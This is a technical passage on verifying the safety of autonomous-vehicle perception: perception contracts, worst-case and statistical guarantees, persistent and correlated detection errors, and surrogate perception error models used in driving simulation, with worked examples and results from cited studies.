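Counting frames instead of drives doesn't reduce the testing needed. A half-hour drive has 18,000 frames, so guaranteeing at most one bad drive in a million by the union bound requires at most one bad frame in 18 billion. Showing this takes about 54 billion good frames, even if every frame counts as independent. At 10 frames a second, that is 1.5 million hours, the same as the three million drives.

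A perception contract doesn't remove the need for this much testing either. If the controller is safe for every permitted estimate and the vehicle model is right, every crash involves a violation, so drives with violations are at least as common as drives with crashes. But testing against a contract gives more information per drive, because engineers can measure how far each estimate was from the edge of the contract instead of only recording whether the drive was safe. A detector that never comes within 50 cm of the edge is more reassuring than one that often comes within 5 cm, even if neither has caused a crash. To get a one-in-a-million figure from these measurements, however, engineers have to assume something about errors larger than any they have observed.

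### The worst-case argument

Written out with its premises, the argument for a worst-case guarantee is:

1. The vehicle model includes every move the real vehicle can make.
2. From every state in R, every permitted estimate leads to another state in R.
3. In operation, the perception module outputs only permitted estimates.
4. The vehicle starts in R.
5. Therefore, the vehicle stays in R.

Conformance is the premise that has to come from data, and there are two common ways to support it.

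One way to choose the error set for a worst-case proof is to permit every error up to the largest one observed in testing. The proof may cover every error in the set, but a new drive could produce a larger one. If the set comes from 300 test drives and the new drive is exchangeable with them, the guarantee holds for that drive with a probability of only about 99.7% (300/301).

Dean and colleagues instead assume that errors change smoothly with position. Their bound needs no probability, but its slope depends on samples and on the assumed smoothness. They also assume that each state produces a single image, but note that many of their results extend to varying images if the variation has a bounded effect on the estimate. They say many vision algorithms can withstand changes such as random pixel noise, gamma corrections (a kind of brightness adjustment) and sparse occlusions. Heavy fog is a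 much larger change, and engineers would have to show separately that its effect is bounded.

The worst-case argument has the advantage of holding whatever order the errors come in. Suppose the small car's error is −1.5 m in 0.1% of frames and zero in the rest, with one control step per frame. From the lane centre, one such error moves the car 0.75 m to the right. A second in the next frame moves it to 1.125 m, out of its lane. If the bad frames are never consecutive, the car has time to steer back and always stays in its lane.

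If errors are independent, two bad frames in a row occur about once in 28 hours. If bad frames always come in pairs, this happens 18 times an hour, so a model that assumes independence would underestimate the rate by a factor of about 500. The controller fails a worst-case analysis in both cases, and that analysis is too strict only if something prevents consecutive bad frames.

### The probabilistic argument

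The argument for a probabilistic guarantee from test drives has different premises:

1. The test drives are independent draws from some distribution.
2. A statistical theorem turns their results into a bound that is correct for that distribution with confidence 1 − δ.
3. Drives in operation come from the same distribution.
4. Therefore, with confidence 1 − δ, at least a share p of drives in operation are safe.

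A probabilistic guarantee doesn't require knowing the largest possible error, and a rare large error slightly lowers the guaranteed probability p instead of defeating the proof. So 300 drives are enough for a useful claim about 99% of drives, while no number of drives can establish an absolute limit on the error. Methods that test only perception and calculate the rest, such as the Markov chains for TaxiNet, also need assumptions about how errors depend on the state and on each other.

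The weak premise is that conditions in operation match those in testing. The CARLA experiment of Cleaveland and colleagues happens to include a mild test of it. The perception data came from drives at a steady speed, but the safety test involved braking. Hard braking pitches a car forward and tilts its camera, so the detection rates could have differed. The full method still gave a correct range, which is reassuring, but both sets of runs used the same simulator and obstacle, and the range was wide enough to stay correct despite a moderate difference.

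### Can anyone establish conformance?

Nobody can formally prove that a perception system conforms to its contract, so a critic could conclude that the contract only replaces one unproven claim with another. The proof about the controller is rigorous, but it depends on a claim about the camera that may be as uncertain as the original claim that the car is safe.

Astorga and colleagues describe a learned contract as a conjecture about why the system stays safe. One image can refute it, and engineers can look for such an image, for example by generating images of rare and borderline situations. Researchers who search for images that fool a network can also use the contract to define what counts as fooling it. Without that definition, they may mostly find errors that the controller can easily tolerate.

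If the critic's objection invalidated these proofs, it would also invalidate safety proofs for cars with perfect sensors, because proofs about physical machines always depend on assumptions nobody can prove. For example, no theorem shows that a real tyre never skids further than the vehicle model allows.

Failing to find a counterexample is weaker evidence for a perception contract than for a tyre model. Skidding depends on a few quantities, and physics gives engineers good reason to expect similar behaviour in similar conditions. Images vary in far more ways, and a network's output can change abruptly between two images that look alike. Checking the contract is a much better test than checking whether the car crashed, but passing it is still far from proving that the contract always holds.

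Engineers can narrow that gap slightly by combining the contract with local robustness. When the small car is 0.9 m right of centre, its contract permits errors down to −1.1 m. Suppose a test image from that position gives an error of −0.6 m, and a verification tool proves that small changes to the pixels can't shift the estimate by more than 0.3 m. The error is then at least −0.9 m for every such altered image, so all of them conform. The proof covers only images almost identical to the tested one.

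### When operation differs from testing

Distribution shift can be a change in how often familiar conditions occur. Suppose a car fails in 0.1% of dry drives and 2% of wet ones. If 10% of the test drives are wet, the measured failure rate is 0.29%. For an owner who drives in the wet half the time, the failure rate is 1.05%. A worst-case guarantee that covers both conditions doesn't depend on how often each occurs, so this shift doesn't affect it.

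New conditions are more serious because they can invalidate both kinds of guarantee. If nobody tested in snow, the permitted set may not contain the errors that snow causes, and the measured failure rate doesn't include them.

Even a slight mismatch between test and deployment conditions can invalidate a guarantee of a very low failure rate. Suppose one drive in 1,000 involves a condition that was absent from testing, and the car fails every time. Its failure rate is then at least one in 1,000, even if three million test drives showed a rate below one in a million. If the failure rate is at most q under tested conditions and a share ρ of drives falls outside them, the overall failure rate can be as high as q + ρ. A one-in-a-million claim therefore requires showing that ρ is below one in a million, which takes about as much data as showing the failure rate itself.

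A failure rate from ordinary drives doesn't apply to adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead the network, because an attacker who paints a false lane line isn't drawing from any distribution. A worst-case proof still applies if the painted line shifts the estimate by an amount within the proof's error bound, but ordinary test images give no evidence that it will. The "adversarial noise" in the theory of Dean and colleagues means only that the proof allows for the worst sequence of errors within the bound, and an attack on the camera could push the errors beyond it.

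### What an operational design domain can repair

An operational design domain restricts the guarantee to conditions that the tests covered. If the domain excludes snow, a crash in snow doesn't contradict the guarantee, but the restriction protects passengers only if the car can detect the snow and stop safely. Engineers also have to define the domain by the conditions that affect the network, such as the combination of brightness and sun angle that caused glare in the landing study by Li and colleagues.

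The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relies heavily on such domains. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) asks applicants to build systems that monitor whether their inputs stay within the domain, in both range and distribution. The systems should also monitor their outputs and confidence, and record the results. Applicants can then use data from daily operation to look for drift from their original assumptions.

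A system can check during a single flight whether the current brightness is within the limits. A change in distribution takes many flights to detect. A rise in wet landings from 10% to 50% would be clear within a few dozen flights, but it takes about 3,000 flights to have a 95% chance of seeing a new condition that affects one flight in 1,000.

EASA is turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it released a draft that extends the guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, and to advanced automation, where the human user may not be present. The consultation closed on 12 August.

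In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". EASA says the amount of evidence should depend on the risk, and suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how operators will detect drift after deployment.

The paper doesn't set a failure rate or require a particular form of guarantee. That flexibility is sensible for systems with very different risks, and lets applicants combine a worst-case proof with statistical tests. But authorities will need to ask what each percentage is measured over. If a landing system conforms to its contract in 99.9% of frames, a five-minute approach at 10 frames a second still contains an average of three violations.

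## Errors that persist over time

Errors from real cameras and lidars often come in runs. Three contract violations in a five-minute landing approach may be minutes apart or in consecutive frames. The Markov chains for TaxiNet, however, assume that, in a given state, each error is independent of the last.

### Why consecutive frames fail together

At 10 frames a second, a car driving at 10 m/s moves only one metre between frames, so consecutive images look nearly the same. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that a detector tends to repeat its mistakes on similar inputs. Whether it finds an object depends mostly on things that change slowly, such as distance, surface and surroundings. In one of their examples, a lidar detector lost a car for three steps, probably because the car was far away and black surfaces absorb laser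 light. False detections persist too, since most come from stationary objects that resemble a vehicle from a particular angle.

Other errors are intermittent. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that detectors often find an object in one frame and miss it in the next, even when little has moved. A tracker, which predicts objects' motion to follow them between frames, can fill such gaps.

A tracker has to decide how long to keep an object that the detector no longer finds. In Motro and Ghosh's example, the tracker initially assigns a 99.9% probability that a car exists, and the detector misses 5% of real cars. If misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. That is less than the initial 0.1% probability that there was no car, so the probability that the car exists falls to 11%.

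Motro and Ghosh instead give each object a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", that changes as a Markov chain. With their settings, an undetectable car has about a 52% chance of staying undetectable at the next step. Three misses in a row are then much less surprising, and the car's probability of existing stays at about 87%. The change improved tracking with all three detectors they tested.

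### A thousand steps of the lane keeper

The small lane keeper illustrates how persistence affects a safety calculation. Suppose it starts at the lane centre and drives for 1,000 steps, with a perception error of −1.5 m in 1% of steps and zero in the rest. As before, it takes two such errors in a row to push the car out of its lane.

A drive has ten errors on average. If errors are independent, each has a 1% chance of being followed immediately by another. Two errors in a row make the car leave its lane, so it does so in about 9% of drives.

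Now suppose each error persists to the next step with probability 0.9. To keep the overall rate at 1%, a step without an error must lead to one with probability 0.001/0.99, or about 0.1%. An average drive still has ten errors, but they come in runs that average ten steps, with about one run per drive. Nine runs in ten last at least two steps, and the car leaves its lane in 60% of drives.

With larger errors, persistence lowers the risk instead of raising it. A single error of −2.5 m moves a centred car to 1.25 m, so the car is safe only in drives without errors. If errors are independent, only about 0.004% of drives (0.99^1000) have none. With 90% persistence, 36% of drives have none, so the risk falls to 64%.

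| Chance that an error persists to the next step | Average run of errors | Car leaves its lane, errors of −1.5 m | Car leaves its lane, errors of −2.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 step | 9.4% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 2 steps | 92.0% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 10 steps | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| 99% | 100 steps | 10.4% | 10.5% |

Assuming independence can therefore make a system look much safer or much more dangerous than it is. Even for the smaller error, more persistence doesn't always increase the risk, which is highest near 50%, where errors form many short runs. At 99% persistence, nearly all the errors fall in about one drive in ten. An engineer who knows only the 1% error rate therefore can't treat either extreme of persistence as the cautious assumption.

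A tracker lowers these figures much less when errors persist. Suppose the lane keeper's tracker adjusts its last estimate for the known steering command, then averages it with the new reading. A single bad reading now produces a series of related errors of −0.75 m, −0.375 m, −0.19 m and so on. However, it moves the car at most 0.375 m, and pushing the car out of its lane takes three bad readings in a row or some much rarer pattern. The tracker cuts the risk from 9% to 0.1% when errors are independent, but only from 60% to 56% with 90% persistence.

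### How long an object stays undetected

In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) varied the frequency and length of detection failures separately. They ran the open-source driving software Apollo in a simulator but replaced its perception module with the true positions of other road users plus artificial errors. In one scenario, the car follows another vehicle to a red light.

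A Markov chain with two states, detected and missed, was used to simulate when perception lost the vehicle ahead. One setting controlled the share of time the vehicle was detected, and the other controlled how long each state lasted on average, up to 10 seconds. The same 75% detection rate can therefore come with gaps of 0.2 seconds or 5 seconds. At 15 m/s, the car travels 3 m during the shorter gap and 75 m during the longer one.

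The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate until that rate reached about 75%, then levelled off. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. The 75% figure is specific to this scenario, software and mix of gap lengths, so it isn't a general target for detectors.

A second scenario gave the opposite result. Perception detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker sometimes lost the link to earlier frames and treated the pedestrian as a new object. As the chance of this approached 50% per frame, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it didn't predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path and didn't brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this to the fatal collision of a test vehicle with a pedestrian in March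 2018. The car could tolerate frequent short failures when the obstacle was already in its path, but not when it had to predict where the obstacle was going.

### Patterns of misperception in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, build one around sequences of errors instead of single frames. They define a hazardous misperception pattern as a driving scenario together with all the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. For each pattern, the probability of a crash is the product of three factors:

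- the probability of the scenario
- the probability of the error sequence in that scenario
- the probability of a crash, given both

In an example from Salay and colleagues, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Its lidar detector processes 10 frames a second, and its tracker drops the stopped vehicle after nine misses in a row. They found from physics and simulation that a crash becomes unavoidable only if the car then fails to brake for at least 0.48 seconds, or five frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses.

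The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Allowing for sampling error raises these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. An approach lasts at most 55 frames, so if misses are independent with probability p, the probability of 14 or more is at most

sum of C(55, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(55−k) for k from 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. This gives 0.001% for ordinary scenes and 0.2% for crowded ones. Weighted by how common each kind of scene is, the bound is about one approach in 10,000. With a stopped vehicle every 500 m, as the example assumes, that allows one crash per 5,000 km. Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of the bound, although their measured miss rate was the lower of the two, because 67 frames leave so much uncertainty.

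The calculation is cautious in one way, since it counts any 14 misses as a crash even though the tracker loses the vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 6.7%, nine in a row would happen in roughly one approach in a billion. But Salay and colleagues acknowledge that misses aren't independent for unusual cars. If the detector misses such a car once, it will probably keep missing it.

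This could easily outweigh the rest of the calculation. If one in every 1,000 stopped cars went undetected in every frame, the chance of a hazardous sequence would be at least 0.1% per approach, ten times the stated bound. Those cars would account for only about 2% of the measured misses, so the problem would not show up in the single-frame miss rate.

Salay and colleagues therefore suggest different formulas for different causes. Rain may make a detector misjudge an oncoming car's position differently in each frame, so they treat those errors as independent while it rains. If the cause is the car's reflective surface, the error will recur in every frame.

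### Errors and the time between failures

Duration is also the main difficulty for Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, who estimate how long an automated vehicle will drive on average before a collision. Their model multiplies two quantities:

failure rate = rate of perception errors × probability of a dangerous situation

The mean time between failures is 1 divided by the failure rate. In drone recordings of German motorways, drivers spent 19.9% of the time in situations where missing the vehicle ahead could cause a collision. Human drivers on those roads have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours. To average even 100,000 hours between such accidents, an automated vehicle could make only one serious detection error every 20,000 hours.

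They then tested a lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three serious misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as an error gives 12.1 errors an hour (the paper misprints this as 12.1 per second) and a collision about every 25 minutes. Counting each miss as one error would give a collision every 2.3 hours. Oboril and colleagues stress that this is an academic detector, and they assumed that every vehicle ahead was standing still.

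The choice also affects how precisely we can estimate the true rate. The 95% confidence interval spans a factor of less than three with 17 independent errors, but a factor of 14 with three events.

Oboril and colleagues treat every frame as a new situation. They point out that one miss of 500 frames therefore counts the same as 100 misses of five frames each. The tracker in Salay and colleagues' example would bridge all of the short gaps. Oboril and colleagues leave the duration of missed detections to future work but consider it for false alarms. In their motorway scenarios, a false alarm has to cause hard braking for more than a second before a serious rear-end collision becomes possible.

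The multiplication also assumes that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. Heavy spray, for example, could hide the vehicle ahead and make its driver brake. In the extreme case, where every error happens in a dangerous situation, the failure rate would be five times as high as the model predicts.

### Errors with a common cause in one image

Errors can also be correlated within a single image, because one cause can corrupt several parts of it. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) studies robots that ask a vision-language model questions such as whether a shelf is clear or a fridge is open. The method finds the smallest set of possible situations whose total probability reaches a target, such as 90%, so that the robot can plan for all of them. It calculates these probabilities by treating the answers as independent.

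Suppose two questions each have an 80% chance of being answered "yes", and the same lighting decides both, so the answers are always equal. The true probabilities are 80% for yes-yes and 20% for no-no. Assuming independence instead gives 64% for yes-yes, 16% for each mixed pair and 4% for no-no. To reach 90%, the method would include yes-yes and both mixed pairs. This set includes two pairs that never occur and leaves out no-no, so it contains the truth only 80% of the time.

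Azran and Keren added artificial correlations of this kind to real model outputs. The sets grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size but still contained the true situation in 84% to 98% of cases. The single most likely situation was correct in as few as 3.8% of cases. On average, the true probability that a set contained the situation was at most 4.4 percentage points below the calculated probability, but in the worst setting only 27% of the sets reached the 90% target.

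These results don't carry over to errors that persist over time. With such errors, a robot that combines several frames as if they were independent becomes too certain instead of too cautious. If each frame gives the right answer with probability 80% and both answers are equally likely beforehand, five matching answers raise the calculated certainty to 99.9%. If the same glare caused all five answers, the certainty should still be 80%.

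### Putting persistence into the model

One remedy is to add the environment to the state of the Markov chain. If w is the condition, such as clear or foggy, and P_w is the chain for that condition, the combined chain has the probabilities

P((s, w), (s', w')) = T(w, w') × P_w(s, s')

where T gives the chance that the condition changes. Errors can then be independent within each condition but still come in runs, because the condition lasts. For the small lane keeper, let one drive in 50 take place in glare, where half the readings have an error of −1.5 m, and let the other drives have no errors. The overall error rate is again 1%, but the car leaves its lane in only 2% of drives, nearly always in glare.

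*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* follows this approach, with one confusion matrix per condition and conditions that stay fixed for a whole period. It leaves gradual changes to future work. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) learn the conditions from data. They group images with similar weather, surroundings, time of day and contrast, and measure the error rate in each group. These rates describe single frames, so they can't show whether one unusual car causes all the errors in a group.

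Another remedy is to add the error to the state, as in the two-state chains of Motro and Ghosh and of Piazzoni and colleagues. This needs labelled sequences instead of separate images, and the number of runs of consecutive errors limits how well engineers can estimate persistence. With a 1% error rate and 90% persistence, 100,000 frames contain about 1,000 errors but only about 100 runs. A two-state chain also makes long runs rare. At 90% persistence, only 0.5% of runs last more than 50 steps, whereas a detector may miss an unusual car for as long as it is in view.

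Memory can make a worst-case contract more permissive too. The small lane keeper's ordinary contract forbids an error of −1.5 m at the edge of the lane. A contract for sequences could allow errors of −1.5 m anywhere, as long as the next reading is exact. The proof needs an invariant in which the offset is between 0 and 1 m after an error and between 0 and 0.5 m after an exact reading. If the offset is at most 0.5 m, an error raises it to at most 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 m. After the next reading, which is exact, the offset is at most 0.5 m again. Conformance is then a property of pairs of consecutive frames, so engineers have to test it on continuous recordings.

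Bounds on whole drives, like those of Geng and colleagues, don't require a model of how one error leads to the next. However, longer recordings don't make up for a small number of drives. If one drive in 50 is foggy, 300 calibration drives contain about six foggy ones, however many frames each has.

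## Perception error models in driving simulation

A driving simulator holds an exact list of the cars and pedestrians in its virtual world. On a real road, the driving software gets a list with some objects missing and others out of place. To reproduce these errors, engineers can render what the camera and lidar would record and run the perception network on the result. They can also skip both steps and use a perception error model as a surrogate for the perception module. The model deletes and moves objects in the exact list about as often as the real module would miss or misplace them.

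The main benefit of replacing a detector with a surrogate model is speed. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) timed a lidar detector at 1.5 seconds per frame on a CPU and their surrogate at 0.017 seconds. A full simulation step took 1.64 seconds with the detector and 0.087 seconds with the surrogate, which made the simulation about 19 times faster. The gap would be smaller on a GPU, where detectors normally run.

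At each step of a simulated drive, the surrogate samples a perceived list y from a distribution p(y | x) that depends on the true state x. The rest of the closed loop runs as usual.

*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) explains that the draw is random because the surrogate's input leaves out some of the information that determines the real output. For example, two cars in the same position may differ in colour, and lidar may miss only the black one.

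The Markov chain for TaxiNet describes the same loop, but there a model checker adds up the probabilities of every possible output. A busy street has far too many possible object lists for that, so engineers run the simulator hundreds of times and count the failures.

### A surrogate fitted to recorded drives

The 2020 experiments on detection gaps used hand-chosen error rates. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) instead fitted the rates to data, using nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 recorded 20-second street scenes from Boston and Singapore. The true positions of objects are marked twice a second. The researchers replayed the raw sensor data to Apollo's perception module and matched the objects it reported to true objects up to 10 m away.

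Their model has three parts:

- Conditions: a grid divides the area around the car into 30° sectors and 10 m rings. Each cell has four versions, for objects that are 0–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100% visible.
- Detection: in each condition, a two-state Markov chain decides whether the module detects an object, given whether it did so at the previous step.
- Position error: for a detected object, a Gaussian distribution gives the ratio of perceived to true distance and the difference between perceived and true angle.

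The detection probabilities come from counts, like those in a confusion matrix. To illustrate the position error, suppose a pedestrian is 20 m straight ahead, and the surrogate draws a distance ratio of 1.05 and an angle error of 2°. The driving software then receives a pedestrian position 21 m away and about 0.7 m to one side.

Each condition needs seven numbers, two for detection and five for position. A single 10 m ring has 48 conditions, so it needs 336 numbers. Because some conditions have little or no data, Piazzoni and colleagues pull each value towards the average of the neighbouring cells, more strongly where data are scarce. A cell without data takes its neighbours' average. This is sensible in open space, but it could hide a blind spot that nobody recorded.

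The simulator's time step also affects how long detection gaps last. With labels every half second, a gap that lasts four steps on average lasts two seconds. If a simulator applied the same chain ten times a second, the average gap would shrink to 0.4 seconds.

### Camera and lidar compared

Piazzoni and colleagues built three surrogates: one for a front camera, one for lidar, and one for camera, lidar and radar together. They inserted each one between SVL, an open-source simulator, and Apollo's driving software, and ran each of three scenarios 500 times. A pedestrian steps into the road in the first scenario, the car comes up behind a vehicle driving at 7 m/s in the second, and the third combines the two. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within 1 m of an obstacle, which the researchers consider as serious as a collision.

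| Scenario | Camera | Lidar | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slow vehicle | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the pedestrian scenario, the camera setup failed because its estimates of the pedestrian's position were so inaccurate that Apollo did not predict the collision. Detection rates would not have predicted this failure. The camera surrogate detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two did, and in the recorded data, the camera's detection rate straight ahead even fell more slowly with distance than lidar's.

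The driving software's reaction matters too. Piazzoni and colleagues report that the combined scenario was safer because two obstacles made Apollo drive more slowly. The improvement over the pedestrian scenario is clear, but the difference between 59.0% and 61.6% could easily be due to chance. They argue that even a safety-aware metric can't suit every driving program, since one program may handle errors well that another handles badly.

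At 95% confidence, 500 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 0.6%, and only for the surrogate, so the zeros in the table don't show that lidar is safe. The surrogate also can't produce false detections, so the runs didn't test how Apollo reacts to them.

### Five's learned surrogates

Sadeghi and colleagues worked at Five, a British company that tested self-driving cars in London. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) explains why Five used surrogates. Rendering sensor data for every test was too expensive, and simulations with perfect object lists missed too much of what happens on real roads.

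Five's surrogate is a small neural network that handles one object at a time. Its inputs include the object's position, speed and size, and how much of it is hidden behind other objects. The network outputs the probability that the detector finds the object, along with the average and spread of the reported position. Sadeghi and colleagues trained it on the outputs of lidar detectors in the CARLA simulator.

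The original detector can also run in CARLA, which allows a direct comparison with the perception error model. In the first test, the car follows a fast vehicle that suddenly changes lanes and reveals a parked car.

| Perception | Hardest braking, as share of maximum | Time of hardest braking | Average distance from the car's position with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar detector | 100% | 13.5 s | – |
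| Neural surrogate | 100% | 13.5 s | 0.4 m |
| Missed detections only | 52% | 15.8 s | 1.6 m |
| Position and speed noise only | 38% | 19.0 s | 4.9 m |
| Perfect perception | 9% | 19.9 s | 4.9 m |

Simulations with noise that never removed an object differed from the detector's result as much as simulations with perfect perception did. The dangerous error here was failing to detect the parked car, which no amount of position noise can reproduce.

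The second test used a different detector and a much larger set of city and motorway drives. The car hit other vehicles 60 times with the detector, 63 times with the surrogate and 23 times with perfect perception. The surrogate came much closer than perfect perception to the detector's collision count, but it matched the detector less well on other measures. The median time between collisions was 41 seconds with the detector and 63 with the surrogate. The car completed 82% of its routes on average with the detector and 94% with the surrogate. The detector sometimes mistook street furniture for an obstacle, which disrupted the driving software, and Five's surrogate can't produce such false detections either.

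### Perception shared between vehicles

Surrogates save even more time when many sensors watch the same street. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2022), in *CoPEM*, give each vehicle and roadside unit its own surrogate, then merge the resulting lists. The merged position is a weighted average in which more precise units count for more. If two units have independent errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the merged error has

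1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

Merging the estimates from two units, each with a typical error of 1 m, reduces the error to about 0.7 m. Glare or rain that causes the same error in both units would remove this benefit.

In the test scenario, a parked truck hides a pedestrian who starts to cross when the car is 20 m away and driving at about 10 m/s. The researchers set the error rates by hand and ran each setup 500 times. A run passed if the car reached its destination and stayed more than 0.5 m from everyone.

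| Perception | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% |
| The car's own sensors | 85.2% |
| 20 more units, no delay | 99.8% |
| 20 more units, 0.5 s delay | 94.8% |
| 20 more units, 1 s delay | 64.6% |
| 20 more units, 1.5 s delay | 0% |

Sharing detections helped at a delay of 0.5 seconds but hurt at 1 second. The harm may be an artifact of the model, which delays the whole merged list, including what the car's own sensors detect. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a car moving at 10 m/s covers 15 of the 20 m before the list shows the pedestrian moving. A real car could act on its own sensors immediately and use the shared data as a supplement.

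### How a surrogate can mislead

A surrogate's errors can vary only with the conditions it includes. The 2023 model of Piazzoni and colleagues omits weather and object type, though they suggest adding both. A truck and a pedestrian in the same cell with the same visibility therefore have the same chance of detection, in sunshine or in rain. As a result, the 99.2% failure rate for the pedestrian scenario is based partly on errors the module made about vehicles.

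Fitting a simple distribution can also remove rare errors. Suppose a detector is exact in 99% of frames and 5 m off, to either side, in the other 1%, which gives its errors a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A Gaussian with the same standard deviation produces errors larger than 0.5 m in about a third of frames but practically never one of 5 m. It makes the detector look worse in ordinary driving and leaves out the errors most likely to cause a crash.

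Surrogates that treat objects separately also miss errors with a common cause, such as glare that hides two pedestrians at once.

Finally, the driving software may take the car into states that are rare in the recordings, where the surrogate relies on smoothing or extrapolation. For example, people who drive to collect data seldom come close to hitting a pedestrian, but the most important seconds of a crash test occur in that situation. The same mismatch between recorded and visited states invalidates a conformal bound when engineers change the controller.

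### Checking surrogates against real detectors

A surrogate is good enough for testing if the car behaves the same way with it as with the real perception module. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that checking this for a surrogate fitted to real data requires tests with a physical vehicle. Comparing the sizes and distribution of the surrogate's errors with those of the real module is easier but less convincing.

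Wong, Zhang and colleagues at Uber's self-driving unit took an intermediate approach in *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020). They ran a planner, the program that chooses the car's path, on both real and simulated perception outputs for the same recorded scenes, then compared the planned paths. Their published measures imply the following collision counts.

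| Simulated perception | Collisions reproduced, per 100 with real outputs | Extra collisions | Distance between planned positions after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 58 | 10 | 9.5 cm |
| Random noise fitted to all objects together | 94 | 271 | 18.0 cm |
| Errors predicted for each object | 64 | 10 | 7.0 cm |
| Errors predicted from the whole scene | 74 | 14 | 5.6 cm |

Noise fitted to the average error did worse on planned position than no noise, and it produced almost three false collisions for every real one. The best surrogate used the map and the positions of all objects, but still missed a quarter of the collisions. Comparing totals, such as Five's 60 and 63, can't reveal such mismatches because missed and extra collisions cancel out.

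More recent work addresses false detections and correlated errors. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) trains a surrogate model that processes all objects together. From the true scene and the map, one network computes a distribution over latent variables that describe the pattern of errors. A second network turns a sample from that distribution into a list of detections, with 128 extra slots for possible false detections.

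The surrogate was compared with three camera-based detectors on nuScenes. Its precision curve was 15% to 32% closer to each detector's than the best simpler surrogate's was. Its position and speed errors also matched the detectors' more closely, although a simpler surrogate was slightly closer on orientation for two of the detectors. A planner's collision rate was 3.2% to 3.4% with the detectors and 3.4% to 3.6% with the surrogate's most likely output.

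Hanselmann and colleagues then searched for errors that would cause a collision, keeping each hidden number within three standard deviations of its mean. The collision rate rose to between 5.9% and 6.3%. The errors behind these collisions were typically no larger than the detector's own, so small errors can make a planner fail if they are arranged in certain ways. The search picks the worst errors it can find, so the new rate isn't the probability of a crash. The test also covers only a three-second plan in a recorded scene, so the car never faces the consequences of its earlier mistakes.

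Rendered sensor data need validation as well. A survey, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), counts 105 studies of how simulated and real conditions differ for perception, 56 of them about cameras alone. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, warn that a network can give the same output for a real image and its synthetic copy while relying on different evidence in each. Across ten image generators, agreement between outputs was at best a weak indicator that the network relied on the same evidence. A surrogate doesn't use images, so agreement on tested scenes gives even less reason to expect agreement in new conditions.

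### Finding failures and proving safety

Simulation with a surrogate samples only some of the errors that perception might make, whereas a proof from a perception contract covers every error the contract permits. Suppose the small lane keeper's errors can lie anywhere between −1.05 m and 1.05 m. A worst-case analysis immediately finds an unsafe run, because five errors of 1.05 m in the same direction move the car 1.02 m from the lane centre. A surrogate that draws each error independently and uniformly from that range puts the car outside its lane only about once in 7 million steps, so there is a 93% chance that the car never leaves its lane in 500 simulated drives of 1,000 steps each.

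If the surrogate instead draws one error at the start of each drive and keeps it, the car leaves its lane in almost 5% of drives. Both surrogates fit the same single-frame data, so engineers can't tell from those data which result to believe.

A simulated crash shows that a sequence of errors is dangerous, but engineers must still check whether the real module can produce it. To turn simulated failure rates into a claim about the real car, they would have to bound the difference between the surrogate and the module. If the probabilities that the two assign to any set of outputs at each step never differ by more than τ, whatever happened earlier in the drive, then their failure probabilities over T steps differ by at most T × τ. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point over 1,000 steps with this bound, τ must be at most 0.001%. None of the comparisons above comes near that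 precision.

Surrogates are therefore better at finding weaknesses and comparing designs than at certifying a car. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) studies how one failure leads to another by injecting detection errors into 200-second drives at rates typical of bad weather. The study repeated each setting 30 times and recorded when the car then misjudged an object's location.

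Some researchers now use the same error models to design controllers. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) notes that work on driving policies usually assumes perfect perception. A related paper, *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), divides perception errors into random jumps, measurement noise and a bias with a fixed limit. A proof can cover every bias within that limit, as a proof based on a perception contract would, but it still has to treat the random jumps probabilistically.

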